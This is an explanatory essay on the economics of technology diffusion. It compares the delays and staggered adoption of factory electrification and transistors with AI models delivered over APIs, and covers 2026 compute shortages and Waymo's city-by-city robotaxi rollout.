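# Whether AI delivered as software escapes the delays that staggered earlier technologies

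## Why did earlier technologies reach different fields at different times?

A general-purpose technology is used in many fields, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in each field that adopts it. The usual examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. A field here means an industry, an occupation or any other activity in which people can use a technology. Economic historians studied these technologies closely because their benefits came so late. Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but the large rise in American manufacturing productivity that historians connect with electric power came in the 1920s. The benefits also reached some fields sooner than others. Transistors were in nearly all hearing aids years before they were in most new computers.

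A company that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model in a data centre can open it to a hospital, a law firm and a machine shop on the same day, over internet connections that all three already have. Whether all three then benefit at the same time depends on how much of the delay in earlier technologies was due to delivery.

### Delay and staggering

A field's delay is the time between a technology becoming available and it improving performance in that field. Staggering is the difference in delay between fields. If a new motor takes thirty years to improve both printing and paper making, the delay is long but there is no staggering. If it takes five years to improve printing and thirty-five to improve paper making, the average delay falls to twenty years, but the staggering rises to thirty.

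An obstacle can delay a technology without staggering its arrival across fields. If it delays every field by ten years, the gaps between them stay the same. Only an obstacle that delays some fields more than others can widen the gaps. Much of the historical literature sets out to explain delay. The economic historian Paul David, for example, remarked in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". A good explanation of that delay may still leave open why one industry adopted electric power before another.

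Some technologies, called embodied technologies, come only inside new equipment. To get electric drive, for example, a factory had to buy motors and wiring, and often new machines as well. Embodied technologies therefore spread at the pace of capital turnover, the gradual replacement of installed equipment as it wears out or stops being worth running. Even after buying the equipment, users usually have to do some inventing of their own before the technology is useful in their particular work, which economists call co-invention.

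Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, the economists who introduced the term "general purpose technology", put co-invention at the centre of their account in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992). They argue that each such technology performs a generic function, a basic operation that many products and processes can use. For the steam engine and later the electric motor, this was continuous rotary motion. For semiconductors, it is binary logic. Neither function looked general at first. People sewed, polished and cut by hand, and nothing about those jobs suggested rotation. A car's carburettor didn't look like a computing problem either. Someone in each trade had to work out how to do its work using the generic function. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the resulting link innovational complementarity, meaning that an advance in the technology raises the return on research in the fields that use it, and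 an advance in those fields raises the return on improving the technology.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account gives two reasons why fields adopt a technology at different times, although neither was its main concern. First, each field has its own break-even price, so a technology becomes worth buying in one field after another as it gets cheaper and better. A kilobit of computer memory cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent by the early 1990s, which made it worth buying in many more fields. Second, suppliers and users wait for each other. A toolmaker who cannot foresee the next motor has reason to put off redesigning the lathe, and a motor maker who earns nothing from a better lathe has little reason to build the motor it needs. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that if the two deal only at arm's length, both innovate "too little, too late".

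### How factories went from shafts to wires

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the electrification of American factories largely from engineering journals of the time. In most factories of the 1880s, a single water wheel or steam engine drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use. By estimates of the time, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped, and sometimes the whole factory.

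Manufacturers initially replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left every shaft and belt in place. In a textile mill, one motor might drive more than a thousand looms. The change was profitable in small plants, because small steam engines wasted fuel, and in places where a distant river could generate the power. Clothing, textile and printing firms switched first because they valued clean air, steady speed and easy control more than most manufacturers did. By 1889, printing and publishing had over a quarter of the motor capacity in manufacturing.

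During the 1890s some engineers began dividing machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. General Electric did this at its works in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting across some forty shops. A group with no work could now stop while the others ran. Short shafts could also point in any direction, which allowed new building layouts. The Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been hard to power with belts from a central shaft.

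The last step was to replace the shafting with a separate motor on each machine. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines, which was reasonable given the costs they could see. A motor driving a group of machines needs to meet only the group's average load, whereas a motor on a single machine has to meet that machine's peak, so separate motors often needed five to seven times as much capacity in total. Fuel savings were too small to settle the argument, because fuel or purchased electricity made up only about half a percent to three percent of production costs.

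Production gains settled it. With a motor on each machine, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that material moved forward from one operation to the next. Overhead cranes could travel through the space that belts had filled. Belts no longer blocked the lamplight, and shafts no longer dripped oil on the work. Machines ran at steady speeds, and a breakdown stopped only one of them. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that, through these effects, output often rose by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Those figures came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, whom Devine judges to have been well ahead of ordinary practice, so they are better evidence of what was possible than of what a typical factory gained.

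Some of this was available in an old building. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding any floor area. The largest gains were harder to get that way, because the old building had taken its form from the shafts. Its walls and roof were heavy enough to carry them, and work moved between floors as well as along them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe what replaced it: a lighter, single-storey factory in which materials flowed in a line and managers could rearrange the machines as the work changed. A firm could not buy that by the motor. It had to build it, and few firms would pull down a plant that still worked. David and Wright put most of the slow pace before the 1920s down to this, the unprofitability of replacing serviceable plants designed for water and steam. (One Maine shoe factory went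 on turning its line shafts with a motor until 1962.)

Devine's figures for the electric share of factory drive look rather different beside the productivity indexes that he reprints from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric motors as a share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
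| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | over 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electric motors went from supplying almost none of the power for factory machinery to supplying more than half, and output per hour rose by 28 percent. Over the next ten years, their share grew by only about 25 percentage points more, while output per hour rose by 72 percent. Anyone dating the change by counting motors would have placed it a decade too early. Devine estimates that giving each machine its own motor became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. Nobody collected figures on this, so the date is inferred from what engineers were still debating, when toolmakers began designing for motors, and when cheap power became available.

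Toolmakers were slow to adapt their machines to electric motors. In 1901 they did not generally build machine tools for direct connection to a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted about 30 percent of their lines. One engineer complained that year that the trade needed a "complete re-design" of its tools with motors alone in view, and a 1928 textbook still reported only a trend in that direction. Power from utilities also took time to spread. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought it from utilities for 57 percent. David and Wright link that shift to a steep fall in real electricity prices after 1914. They link the fall partly to politics, since utilities had by then largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could connect regional networks. Manufacturers also lacked knowledge of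 how to use motors well. A factory that merely switched to them did not automatically produce more, so from 1905 Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and provided free engineering and installation.

Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity gains of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and David and Wright calculate that industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. That gave every manufacturer a reason to reorganise, whether or not it used electric motors. The gains from electricity may also have arrived faster than the usual account suggests. *Powering Up Productivity* compares industries and counties between 1890 and 1940 according to their need for energy and their distance from early hydroelectric plants. It finds that electricity raised labour productivity rapidly, and that new capital and new organisation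 quickly followed. National figures could still have lagged if most factories had not yet electrified in earnest. The delay would then lie mainly before adoption, and less in a long period of learning afterwards. Records of individual factories would help to settle this, but the manuscript returns of the manufacturing census no longer exist, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes, and most of the evidence consists of averages for whole industries.

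### How far apart were the fields?

The electric motor spread more evenly than its reputation suggests, at least within manufacturing. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) traced the electric share of horsepower in fifteen branches of industry and found that it rose strikingly uniformly. The branches were furthest apart around 1919, and those that led in 1890 were mostly still ahead in the 1930s. Information technology spread much less evenly. Of 62 sectors of the American economy, six had put more than 5 percent of their capital into computers and software by 1975, while some made no substantial start until after 1985. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because the electricity figures cover only factories, which are more like one another than they are like banks and farms.

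The evenness makes sense once we separate the causes. Cheap utility power reached a city's printers and bolt makers at the same time, so its late arrival held them all back. It did favour small firms, many of which could not have afforded a generating plant. The age of an industry's buildings, however, depended on how fast the industry was growing. Makers of transport equipment and electrical goods, whose output grew by around 10 percent a year in the first quarter of the twentieth century, were building new plants anyway and could design them around electric motors. Stagnant industries had to wait for their old plants to wear out.

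Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, concludes that the long lags in electrification came from the technical difficulty of each application. He studied urban transit, printing and paper making, comparing adoption before and after engineers found a workable electric solution to each industry's particular problems. Once a solution existed, electrification was generally quick, so users' slow adaptation can explain less of the delay. Three industries is a small sample and may not be typical. But his explanation directly addresses why industries adopted electricity at different times, while the argument that old plants were still serviceable does so only in part. The two explanations are compatible, since old buildings may account for much of the average delay and unsolved engineering problems for much of the order in which industries electrified.

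### A model in which fields adopt in turn

Economists have tried to explain that order with a theory. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models sectors adopting a new technology one after another. The mechanism comes from Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In that paper, a new technology has an effect only once its users have enough complements, meaning inputs compatible with it, such as a lathe with a mounting for a motor. Complements made for the old technology do not fit the new one, so each adoption has two phases. At first, firms keep producing with the old technology while some of their workers leave production to develop the new complements, and output stagnates or falls. Later, when there are enough complements to make the switch profitable, output grows.

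In a simplified version, suppose the new technology is twice as good as the old for any given number of complements. A field with 100 complements for the old technology then gains by switching once it has more than 50 for the new. If its engineers design ten a year, it switches after about five years, while a field that also needs 50 but can design only two a year switches after about twenty-five, even though the technology became available to both on the same day. With many such fields, the economy goes through a series of these two-phase cycles, which ends in a period of sustained growth.

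Helpman and Trajtenberg applied the model to the transistor and tried to describe its early and late adopters in terms of the model's parameters. According to Petsas (2003), in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, the order they reported was hearing aids, radios, computers, the car industry and then telecommunications. The model can describe a known sequence, which gives it some support, but much less than if it had predicted one.

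Petsas uses a simpler rule, borrowed from the study of epidemics. If ω is the share of industries that have adopted the technology, it grows at the rate δω(1 − ω). This produces the familiar S-shaped curve, because growth is slow while there are few adopters to copy, fastest when half the industries have adopted, and slow again when few are left. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4/δ years, so doubling δ halves every gap between early and late adopters. However, all the industries in this model are structurally identical, so it can't predict whether printing or paper making will adopt first. If faster delivery raises δ, it shrinks delay and staggering together. It need not do so in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, because each field must still make its own complements after the technology arrives.

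The transistor also reached different fields at different times, though on a smaller scale. The first transistor hearing aid in the United States went on sale in 1952, and by 1954, according to the Computer History Museum's timeline entry *1952*, 97 percent of hearing aids used only transistors. Their wearers would pay extra for something small that used little power. Most new computers had transistors by 1960. Different uses needed different transistors, and the museum's *Inventing the Transistor* lists one design for rugged airborne systems, another for high-speed logic and another for the guidance computer of the Polaris missile. (It also mentions early transistor amplifiers in AT&T's long-distance network, so describing telecommunications as "late" must refer to general use.) Lasers, which David and Wright note that other scholars class as general-purpose, needed still more separate devices.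 Supermarket scanning, eye surgery and fibre-optic communication use light of different wavelengths and powers, so a laser built for one is of little use for the others.

### Four causes and an invented example

Earlier technologies show four causes of delay that can be tested against AI. A field may have to wait for equipment, meaning machines, buildings and wiring at a price that makes them worth buying. It may also have to wait for tailoring, meaning a version of the technology that suits it, like the redesigned lathe or the airborne transistor. Retraining and reorganisation take time because people have to learn new work and managers have to rearrange it. Regulation adds a wait for laws, licences and official approvals. In factory electrification, regulation mostly affected the power companies, and through them every industry they served, but a rule that applies to one profession can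 delay that profession alone.

The effect of removing one of the four depends greatly on how they combine. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Each is a wait in years. All the waits in a field start on the same day and run at the same time, so the field's delay equals its longest wait.

| Invented field | Equipment | Tailoring | Retraining and reorganisation | Regulation | Delay | Delay with no equipment wait |
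|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine shop | 14 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Accounting office | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Clinic | 6 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the technology no longer needs any new equipment, the machine shop's delay falls by eight years, because equipment was its longest wait. The office and the clinic wait as long as before. The clinic avoids six years of equipment purchases, but its licence still takes twelve years. The average delay falls from 11.3 years to 8.7, but the gap between the earliest and latest fields is still six years, with the machine shop now first instead of last.

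A delay shared by every field can even hide differences in their other delays. If all three fields had also had to wait fourteen years for cheap electricity, the technology would have reached them all in year fourteen. With cheap electricity from the start, it would have reached the office in year eight and the clinic in year twelve.

The result assumes that the waits run at the same time. If each wait began only after the previous one ended, the delays would add up to 26 years for the machine shop, 17 for the office and 30 for the clinic. Removing the wait for equipment would then shorten the delay in every field, by 14, 3 and 6 years respectively. Real cases fall between these two extremes. A manufacturer in 1905 could train electricians while the old steam engine wore out, but could not arrange the machines in the order of the work until there was a building to put them in.

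## Does AI need new equipment, and where?

Of the four delays, the wait for equipment is the easiest to quantify. Suppose an industry's machines last L years and it bought them at an even pace, so it replaces 1/L of them each year. A technology that comes only in new machines then reaches half of the stock after L/2 years and all of it after L. It takes twenty years to reach half of the lathes if they last forty years, and two years to reach half of the office computers if they last four. Offices therefore reach the halfway point eighteen years before machine shops, even if every buyer in both fields chooses the new technology from the first day.

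The formula holds for an industry of constant size, and growth shortens the wait. If a stock of forty-year machines grows by 10 percent a year while the old ones retire at the same steady pace, the old machines' share of the stock after t years is (1 − t/40) ÷ 1.1^t. That share falls to half in less than six years, compared with twenty years without growth.

Economists call all the machines built in one year a vintage. In 1960 Robert Solow built a theory of growth on the idea that each vintage keeps the technology of its year for as long as it runs. If new machines improve by 3 percent a year and the average machine is ten years old, the average machine is about a quarter less productive than the newest. *Endogenous Growth Theory in a Vintage Capital Model* (Bardhan and Priale, 1996) cites a study of seven rich countries over the century after 1880, which found that equipment was younger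 on average when the stock was growing faster.

Machines don't have a fixed lifetime, though, because the owner decides when to stop using them. The economist W. E. G. Salter, also writing in 1960, said the owner should keep an old machine until running it costs more than buying and running a new one. The price paid for the old machine doesn't count, because that money is gone either way. Say an old loom costs $8 to run for each roll of cloth, and a new one would cost $5 to run plus $4 toward its purchase price. The owner should keep the old loom, even though the new one costs less to run. Once the total for the new loom falls to $7, the owner should replace the old one.

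In Bardhan and Priale's version of the rule, a firm scraps a machine when its operators' wages use up the whole value of what it makes. Suppose output per worker on the newest machines rises by 2 percent a year, and the wage stays at 60 percent of that output. A machine then lasts about 26 years, because a worker using a machine that old produces only 60 percent as much as one using the newest. If the wage is 70 percent, the machine lasts about 18 years. Salter thought differences in how long machines were kept explained much of the gap between American and British productivity. The best plants in the two countries were about equally good, but Britain had a much longer "tail" of old ones, which its lower wages kept worth running.

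How long a field waits for new equipment therefore depends on how durable its machines are, how fast it is growing and what it pays its workers. These factors differ from field to field, so capital turnover staggers adoption as well as delaying it.

### What a customer needs

A customer who wants to use an AI model usually has nothing to scrap. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their models in data centres, and customers reach them through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A clinic that wanted summaries of its referral letters would go through these steps:

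1. Someone at the clinic opens an account with the provider and receives a key, a long secret code that identifies the clinic in every request.
2. The clinic's software sends a request over the internet, containing the key, the name of a model, the letter and an instruction to summarise it.
3. The provider's computers check the key and the clinic's usage limit, then pass the request to a group of chips that already holds the model.
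4. The model writes the summary and the provider sends it back, usually within seconds. The provider charges by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word.

The clinic can use almost any computer that can open a web page. A long request of 8,000 tokens is about 30 kilobytes of text, which takes roughly a quarter of a second to send over a slow connection of one megabit a second. A law firm or a machine shop would send the same kind of request to the same address. Someone may still have to connect or rewrite the clinic's old software to get the summaries into its patient records, and robots and vehicles still have to be built in a factory. But for work that people already do at a computer, customers wait almost no time for equipment.

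### Replacing the model

Installing a better model also takes little new equipment, unless the new model is much larger. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up about 500 gigabytes when compressed. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips has over 13,000 gigabytes of memory. A provider can therefore put a new model into service by copying a file onto racks it already has.

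The customer then changes the model's name in its requests, which may mean editing one line of code. Some names always point to the latest version, so the customer has nothing to edit. The provider typically keeps the old model running for a while and announces a date after which requests for it will fail.

Under Salter's rule, a machine's owner decides when to replace it, so a factory could keep its line shafts for as long as they were worth running. With a hosted model, the provider sets the date after which customers can no longer use it. Bardhan and Priale criticise some modern growth theories for the extreme assumption that each new product instantly displaces every older one. That assumption describes a hosted model on its retirement date fairly well, though it is a poor description of lathes.

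Customers sometimes resist. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users complained that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "effort" of its Claude models, a setting that affects how much computing they use on a request. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that developers then complained of ignored instructions and careless work, and that an analysis under the name of Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, concluded that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, and that the company had lowered the setting because users found that Claude consumed too many tokens. Whoever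 was right, central delivery had brought an unwelcome change to many people at once. Claude Code users could turn the setting back up, but Pro subscribers using the desktop app could not.

A business can postpone a change by specifying an exact version in its requests, and it has good reason to do so if it has tested its product against that version. It can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, and run it unchanged for years. But it then needs its own or rented chips, so it again has to wait for equipment.

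Even without that wait, customers start at different times. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that individual developers and young startups adopt a product like Claude Code many months before a large company that sells food. Amodei attributed this to things like legal review, security checks and persuading managers. He has a product to sell and may well underestimate the gap, but "many months" is far shorter than the decades that factories took.

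### The machines in the data centre

The provider still needs a great deal of equipment: specialised chips, buildings, cooling and an electricity supply. Putting it all in data centres lets customers share it. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, and a single read can serve every request they are handling at that moment.

Epoch AI calculated how much processing requests together saves on one 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6, with requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Ignoring practical losses, the rack needs about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds to process B requests together while memory is the bottleneck, and about 1.5B milliseconds once calculation becomes the bottleneck, at around 869 requests. By these formulas, 100 requests take 0.92 seconds and 869 requests take 1.30 seconds, so the rack handles nearly nine times as many requests in 42 percent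 more time. The same chips can process the clinic's letter and the law firm's contract at the same time. A small firm with its own rack would rarely have enough requests to fill it.

Building a data centre takes far longer than copying a file. Amodei told Patel that it takes "a year or two" to build or reserve one, so providers must order capacity before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion. But if the company bought computing power on that assumption and revenue reached $800 billion instead, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic therefore buys less than its most hopeful forecast would require, and accepts that it may have to turn paying customers away. By April, according to Nolan, annualised revenue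 had already reached $30 billion, too soon for a data centre ordered in January to be ready.

Capacity is nevertheless growing fast compared with any earlier equipment. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* added an estimate of the capacity to run agents, which are AI systems that use software tools on their own to carry out tasks with many steps. Agents repeatedly reread long inputs, so running them depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw calculation, and newer chips have improved on all three.

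| What Epoch AI measured | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total computing capacity, November 2026 estimate | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity to run a model of fixed size, May 2026 estimate | 3.4-fold |
| Capacity to run agents, November 2026 estimate | 4.6-fold |
| Tokens processed, at Google and across all providers | about 10-fold |

Only the last row measures use, and it has grown much faster than the others. It is a loose proxy for demand, because a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model, and Epoch AI doesn't know how the mix of models has changed.

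The length of the requests matters almost as much as their number. Epoch AI estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could generate 20 billion tokens a second in reply to inputs of 8,000 tokens. The figure drops to 6 billion with inputs of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with inputs of 128,000. An agent working through a large body of code can thus use forty times as much capacity per token generated as someone asking a short question, so a shortage will affect programmers long before it affects people who want help with a letter.

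Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. For requests of medium length, supply was then between 1.5 and 30 times demand. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of supply to demand falls by about two-thirds each year, so the spare capacity would run out in five months to a little over three years. The chips counted made up only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and including the rest would delay both dates by about ten months. The estimate is too wide to show whether there was a shortage, but what providers did in 2026 provides more evidence.

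### Shortage and surplus in 2026

In the spring Anthropic had a series of outages and tightened its usage limits at peak hours, while the cost of chips rose across the industry. Nolan also reports widespread speculation that the company had reduced Claude's effort to save computing power. A spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades its models to serve more customers, so that change is weak evidence of a shortage.

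The usage limits are better evidence, because Anthropic later loosened them when it secured more capacity. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company announced that it had agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. From the same day, it doubled the amount that paying users of Claude Code could do in five hours, ended the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers, and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Anthropic expected the new capacity within a month because the data centre already existed. Its 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom, which depends on new equipment, starts to deliver only in 2027.

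Other companies also ran short of computing power. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) reported in October that bitter rivals were forming alliances and executives were intervening personally to get it. On 17 November, many users of the Chinese company DeepSeek complained of new daily quotas, which some had used up in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). TechRadar's *'It is unacceptable'* reported that subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan noticed a cut in their quota after 1 December, though a company can cut quotas to save money as well as chips.

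By then there were also signs of surplus. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Soon afterwards, brokers told the publication that some AI startups had rented more servers than they could use (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic was returning chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents. However, EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that chip rents rose in November.

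Shortage and surplus can exist together because computing power doesn't move freely. A startup's unused servers in America can't serve a DeepSeek user until someone takes over the contract, and American export rules may forbid that. Epoch AI also points out that the leading AI companies don't use much of the world's AI computing power, so they can rent more when they run short. By December, the limit seems to have been local and shifting. Several large providers had too little computing power at various times in the year, but it's hard to argue that the world as a whole had run out.

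### One shared wait, or a queue?

When a provider opens a data centre, customers in every field can use it on the same day. If providers served requests strictly in the order they arrived, a shortage of computing capacity would slow all fields alike. The fields would then share a single wait for equipment, like the factories' wait for cheap electricity, instead of each waiting for its own.

In practice, providers ration capacity through prices and usage limits, and some fields can pay more than others. Suppose programming, law and customer service each need 100 units of capacity, and programming pays the most and customer service the least. The data centres have 100 units today, and their capacity grows 3.4-fold a year. Programming uses all the capacity at first. Law has all it needs after about seven months, and customer service after about eleven. Scarcity does stagger adoption, but in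 this example the gap between the first field and the last is less than a year.

The example depends on programming never needing more than its 100 units. If its needs grow tenfold a year, they will exceed what the data centres can supply, and the other two fields will get nothing for as long as that continues. The other fields' access therefore depends on whether the best-paying users ever have enough, and in 2026 they showed little sign of it. An Epoch AI data insight from October found that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Growth like that can't last long, since it would multiply use four-thousandfold in a year. But it does mean that AI companies' researchers compete with customers for the same chips, and a company can serve its own staff first.

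Cheaper models would reduce the effect of a shortage on poorer fields. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage the largest models would go to the most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users moved to smaller ones. Smaller models improve quickly. In spring 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored close to where OpenAI's GPT-5 had been the previous August on an index that combines many tests. It cost less than a seventh as much per output token as OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5. A field that could afford only the cheaper model therefore got roughly the best performance of nine months before. (Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot, which develops Kimi, sells close to cost and OpenAI at a 50 percent margin, so the two models differ less in running cost than in price.) If that pattern holds, high prices would leave poorer fields months behind the richest but wouldn't shut them out.

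*AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported in June that firms facing higher AI bills were turning to Chinese and open-source models to stretch their budgets. The usage covered by a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at API prices, so the price could depend far more on the type of contract than on the customer's field. In November, according to EconoTimes, paid token use rose by 79 percent in a month while the average price per token fell by 39 percent. The average price falls when customers switch to cheaper models or when providers cut prices, and in both cases work that was not worth the old price becomes worth doing.

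Salter's rule may also help AI spread, because it now applies to the data centre. The owner of an older chip will keep renting it out as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep, even when a newer chip does the same work for much less. Old looms held back the mills that kept them, but old chips add to a supply that many customers share, and their falling rents suit the customers who can pay least.

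### Capacity and connections by country

Most of this equipment is in one country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A law firm in Nairobi can send requests to a data centre in Tennessee, whereas a factory in 1910 could not have run on machines across an ocean. The location of AI chips is therefore a much weaker guide to who can use them, at least while no government withdraws the model from foreign customers.

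Some fields can't easily send their data abroad. Anthropic reports that customers in financial services, healthcare and government increasingly need computing capacity in their own region to comply with rules on where data may go, so it plans to add some in Asia and Europe. Until a region has that capacity, a hospital there may have to wait for construction while a nearby advertising agency already uses the same model from overseas. In these cases the need for equipment again delays particular fields, by a year or two in each region that has to build.

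A fast connection matters less for AI than for video, because the requests are smaller. A village clinic with a weak mobile signal can send a letter to be summarised nearly as easily as a hospital with fibre. But roughly a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet, and many of them still lack mobile coverage or can't afford a phone.

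## Which uses of AI still wait for machines?

A law firm can use an AI model to draft contracts without installing new machinery, but a delivery company would need new machines for AI to deliver its parcels. How long a field waits for equipment depends on what work remains after the model gives its answer.

Some work begins and ends on a computer, such as writing software, checking accounts or translating a manual. In other work, AI advises a person who then acts. A mechanic can photograph an engine and ask a model what is wrong with it. This requires no new machine, but the mechanic still has to change the part. If finding the fault takes 30 minutes of a two-hour repair, an instant diagnosis shortens the job by a quarter. A better model can save more only by suggesting a quicker way to do the remaining 90 minutes of work. Other uses require AI to move things itself, through a vehicle, a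 robot or a laboratory instrument that somebody must first build or adapt.

In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37 percent of American jobs, earning 46 percent of wages, could be done entirely from home. They used US government surveys of what each occupation involves and ruled out those that depend on such things as working outdoors, driving or handling objects. The share was 76 percent in finance and insurance but only 4 percent in hotels and restaurants. Working from home is a rough proxy for working on a computer, since it includes most teaching and leaves out the paperwork that nurses and builders do. Still, the estimate suggests that a little under half of American wages pay for work that AI could reach without a new machine at the customer's end, and that the share of such work varies widely by industry.

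### Waymo, city by city

Self-driving taxis show what happens when AI needs a machine. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was carrying passengers in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The fleet sizes and areas below, except the area for Las Vegas, are Bloomberg figures from Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. The dates are for the first public riders, who in many cities needed an invitation.

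| Metropolitan area | Opened to riders | Robotaxis, September 2026 | Square miles served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | over 500 | 350 |
| San Francisco | 2023 | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | 2024 | over 900 | over 120 |
| Austin | March 2025 | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | January 2026 | over 200 | 100 |
| Dallas | February 2026 | 100 | 50 |
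| Houston | February 2026 | over 50 | 50 |
| Orlando | February 2026 | over 50 | 60 |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | dozens | over 60 |
| Nashville | by August 2026 | over 100 | 60 |
| Denver | September 2026 | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | September 2026 | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | September 2026 | dozens | 50 |
| Las Vegas | by October 2026 | not known | 24 (October) |

Herger puts the total at 3,800 or more, and about two-thirds of those cars were in the three areas that opened first. A new version of the driving software can reach Houston and San Francisco on the same night, but San Francisco has more than twenty times as many cars to run it. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five cities. Lambert (2026) points out in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that this is about the size of the whole zone Tesla's rival service covers in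 Houston.

A robotaxi service needs vehicles before it can open in a new city. Waymo buys cars from other manufacturers and fits them with sensors and computers, partly at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. Its newer van, the Ojai, is meant to cost less than the modified Jaguar it relied on for years, and about 300 were carrying passengers in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). The service also needs depots, and staff who can help the cars remotely when they have trouble.

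Mapping and testing come next. Waymo planned to start in Germany by mapping a city's streets and driving them with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the next steps. The company compares the software's driving in the new city with a proven baseline, adjusts the software for local peculiarities, checks the result on the road and in simulation, and includes the changes in a regular software release. Employees usually ride first, then invited members of the public, then anyone with the app.

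Waymo writes that it finds fewer local peculiarities in each new city, and the dates from Dallas and San Diego fit that claim. In Dallas, driverless cars started running in late 2025, Waymo admitted invited riders the following February, and it opened the service to everyone by mid-August. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in early July that driverless rides for employees would soon start in San Diego, and by Waymo's account anyone there could hail a car from 14 October. These last stages took roughly nine months in Dallas and three in San Diego, though neither figure includes the earlier mapping and testing with a person at the wheel.

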